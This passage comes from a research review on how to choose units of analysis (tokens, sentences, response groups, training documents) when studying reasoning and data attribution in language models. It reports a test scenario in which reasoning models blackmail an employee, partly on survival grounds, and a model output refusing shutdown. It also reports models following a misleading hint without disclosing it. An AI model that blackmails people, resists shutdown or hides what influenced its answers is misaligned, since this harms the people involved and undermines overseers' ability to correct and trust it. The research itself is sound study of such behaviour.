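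The filter matters because a model's new sentences often paraphrase the original. Suppose the original sentence leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and a sentence with a different meaning does so 30% of the time. If 40 of the 100 new sentences are paraphrases, the success rate without the filter is 50%, so the original sentence appears to add 30 percentage points instead of 50.

Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, including those that send the model back to an earlier step, had larger effects on average than calculations or recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. That method can miss the effect of a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the model can't answer correctly until it has done the calculation.

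In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct answer declined from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. It later got 19, noticed that this conflicted with 20, and worked out why. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal the thirteenth sentence's importance.

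Working with sentences also takes much less computation. Continuations that start after one sentence can also serve as those that start before the next, so a typical response needs about 14,400 of them, compared with about 420,000 for the same precision at every token. However, the method can't distinguish a case where the whole sentence was decisive from one where its first word had already determined the outcome. Substituting single tokens within the most important sentences could separate the two cases.

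The similarity filter may also understate the importance of calculations. It compares sentences by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the embeddings of "it arrives at 10:15" and "it arrives at 10:05" are probably very similar. If the filter treats these sentences as paraphrases, it discards the comparison that would reveal an arithmetic error. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy when few new sentences differ from the original.

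As a partial check, the team blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions in later sentences changed. The effects between sentences correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Blocking attention isolates direct effects, so the two methods measure somewhat different things, and the correlation is only modest support for the resampling results. Ten problems of medium difficulty are also a narrow basis for claims about reasoning in general.

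### When a sentence is too small

Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model might express the idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the response. They count the attempts this takes and measure how the idea's absence affects the outcome.

They applied this to a test scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee over an affair. Across four reasoning models, sentences about the model's own survival, a possible motive for the blackmail, usually disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them completely hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. With the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

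The result for survival is more convincing than the result for planning, because the planning measurement has part of the effect built in. It selects continuations in which the model never returns to a blackmail plan, and in those the model is, almost by definition, less likely to blackmail anyone.

Some influences don't come from any single sentence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor favours answer B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the response and let the model finish it 100 times.

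The model chose the hinted answer more often as more sentences were kept, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small decisions, such as which facts to recall. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. This difference is clear over many responses, but nobody can identify where a "Wait" is missing in a single response. Testing one sentence at a time could make each seem harmless and miss their combined effect.

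### Uncertainty about outcomes and strategies

Groups of responses can also be the right unit. Entropy often falls during reinforcement learning, and researchers worry that the model is losing the ability to explore. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that the fall could mean the model has stopped making certain mistakes, settled on one wording or abandoned a valid way of solving the problem.

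They separate these cases with the chain rule, applied to categories of response instead of positions. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of a correct answer, then

H(response) = H(R) + P · H(response | R = 1) + (1 − P) · H(response | R = 0)

This holds because the response determines R, so R adds no uncertainty once the response is known. The entropy of correct responses splits again by whether their reasoning is valid. For responses with valid reasoning, it splits into uncertainty about the strategy and uncertainty about how the model carries it out and words it.

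Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using two equally common strategies, each with two equally common wordings. The other half of its responses are split evenly among eight wrong ones. The table compares this model with two that always succeed. Model A still uses both strategies, each in both of its wordings, while model B uses one strategy in four wordings.

| Source of entropy | Before training | Model A | Model B |
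|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety among wrong responses | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of strategy | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Choice of wording | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Total | 2.43 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy and entropy, but only A still uses both strategies. No sum over tokens can distinguish them, because the difference depends on which responses count as the same solution.

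Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement learning methods. They found that entropy predicted accuracy poorly. One method, GTPO, reduced average token entropy to nearly zero early in training, yet raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36% to 71%.

Failed responses had higher average token entropy than successful ones in all 12 comparisons. Hard problems alone could produce this pattern, as with the earlier comparison by He and colleagues, so the team repeated the analysis on 40 to 57 problems per model that had both successes and failures. Failed responses still had higher entropy in all 12 cases, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of them, so differences between problems don't fully explain the pattern. It remains unclear whether models go wrong because they are uncertain or become uncertain after going wrong.

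The team grouped valid solutions into strategies by their main idea and computed an effective number of strategies, e^H, where H is the entropy of the choice among them. Two equally common strategies count as 2, and a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4. Every trained model with a usable result had a lower effective number than its starting model. The 3-billion-parameter models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their starting model's number, and the 7-billion-parameter models kept between 85.9% and 96.2%.

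Models that kept more strategies were also more likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts. This correlation rests on only five or six models of each size, and GTPO scored lowest on both measures at both sizes. Four of the six smaller models did slightly better on the 64-attempt test after training than before, so a mild narrowing of strategies need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve. The estimates come from one training run per method and depend on another model's judgment of which solutions are valid. The team did not measure the variety of wording within a strategy, so the complete breakdown in the table remains theoretical for real models.

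### Training documents and their tokens

Analysis with influence functions uses a large and a small unit together. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would change if a particular text appeared once more in its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

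Let q be the gradient of the output's log-probability and r the gradient of the training text's log-probability. The estimated influence is q · C · r, where the matrix C corrects for the curvature of the loss. A text's loss is a sum over its tokens, so r is the sum of a gradient for each token, and

influence ≈ q · C · r₁ + q · C · r₂ + … + q · C · rₙ

If three tokens contribute 0.03, −0.01 and 0.08, the text's influence is 0.10, and one more copy of the text would make the output about 10% more likely. The token contributions add up exactly to the text's influence, although the influence itself is an approximation.

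The document is the natural unit for finding out what kind of text a model learned something from. One output that Grosse and colleagues studied was a refusal to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the output but were unrelated to its meaning, while those for the largest model were related to it in theme. Token scores then help a reader find the relevant passage in a long text.

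Individual token scores are harder to interpret. For their main visualisations, the researchers split the gradient by the position where the computation happens, which gives the same total. A position's internal state carries information from earlier tokens and affects the prediction of later ones. If the model gathers the content of a clause at its final comma, the comma can get a high score. The highlighting also falls one token early. When the model learns to predict "George" after "President", the highlight is on "President". The researchers learned little from whether a single token's score was positive or negative.

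A document's total influence score can hide a few important tokens among many irrelevant ones. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. They checked how many of those documents the influence scores ranked at the top. In one setting, a simple gradient method found 1% of them when it averaged scores over all tokens and 30% when it averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

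The other part of their remedy changes the loss. The gradient of the usual loss contains the same factor of 1 − p as the policy gradient, so a token the model now predicts confidently contributes little, even if the model learned the fact from it. The loss −log[p/(1 − p)] removes this factor. In the same setting, combining it with the top-ten rule found all the documents.

The new loss also helped in a test with real facts, in which the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. For one method, TRAK, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%, so more of the removed documents mattered. Picking the top ten tokens changed the results of this test by at most six points, in either direction. How far a document's influence concentrates in a few tokens seems to depend on the kind of text.

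Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, found that texts with extremely concentrated influence often looked irrelevant, and marked them as spurious. Their cut-off corresponds to roughly two tokens carrying all the influence, far fewer than ten, so the two findings can both be right. But a high token score alone is not evidence that the model learned the fact in question from that document.

A method that looks for the training sentences that taught a model a fact can pick ones that don't state the fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that link two names, such as Paris and France, and looked at facts that only the model with those sentences had learned. Of the ten Wikipedia sentences that one common method ranked as most influential for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.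 A sentence that mentions Paris but not France shares a token with the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't state the relation between them. Such sentences may still help a model guess the answer, so some of the high rankings could be correct.

The influence estimates themselves may also be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most tests, partly because a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. If a document's score is unreliable, splitting it exactly over the document's tokens does not make it more reliable.

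*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measures a token's influence as the absolute difference in its log-probability between two updated versions of the model. Using absolute values avoids having to interpret signs, but the token scores no longer add up to the change in the document's log-probability.

### The case for tokens, and the objections

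Tokens have practical advantages as a unit of analysis. One pass through a model gives the log-probability and entropy at every position of a response, while resampling its sentences takes thousands of continuations. Researchers can compare two models with the same vocabulary at exactly the same positions, without deciding where a step begins or which solutions share a strategy. If a quantity is additive, they can also sum token values into sentence or response scores later, whereas dividing a sentence score among its tokens requires new measurements.

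Token boundaries depend partly on the tokenizer. One tokenizer may treat "385" as a single token and another as three. Suppose two models assign a sentence the same log-probability of −12, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. Their average losses per token are then 1.2 and 0.8, although they predicted the sentence equally well. The "top 20% of tokens" would also cover different stretches of text. Comparing total log-probabilities for the same text fixes the mismatch in average loss, but the top tokens would still cover different text.

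A token's meaning also depends on its context. "Not" can reverse a conclusion or belong to "not only", and "5" can be an answer or a page number. Averaging over all occurrences of a token mixes these uses. Predicting even one occurrence can draw on several skills, as the work on splitting a token's loss showed, so the token is not a natural smallest unit either.

### Matching the unit to the question

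A good rule is to use the smallest stretch of text that can have the property being studied by itself. If paraphrasing a passage would leave the property unchanged, single tokens are probably too small. Tokens are a sensible unit for studying a sentence's log-probability, which changes when the sentence is paraphrased. Paraphrasing does not change whether a sentence proposes a new plan, so a study of plans should compare whole sentences. A study of how many plans a model has available should compare groups of responses.

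When the right unit size is unclear, researchers can test more than one. If replacing five sentences together changes the answer much more often than replacing any one of them, the effect comes from the passage as a whole.
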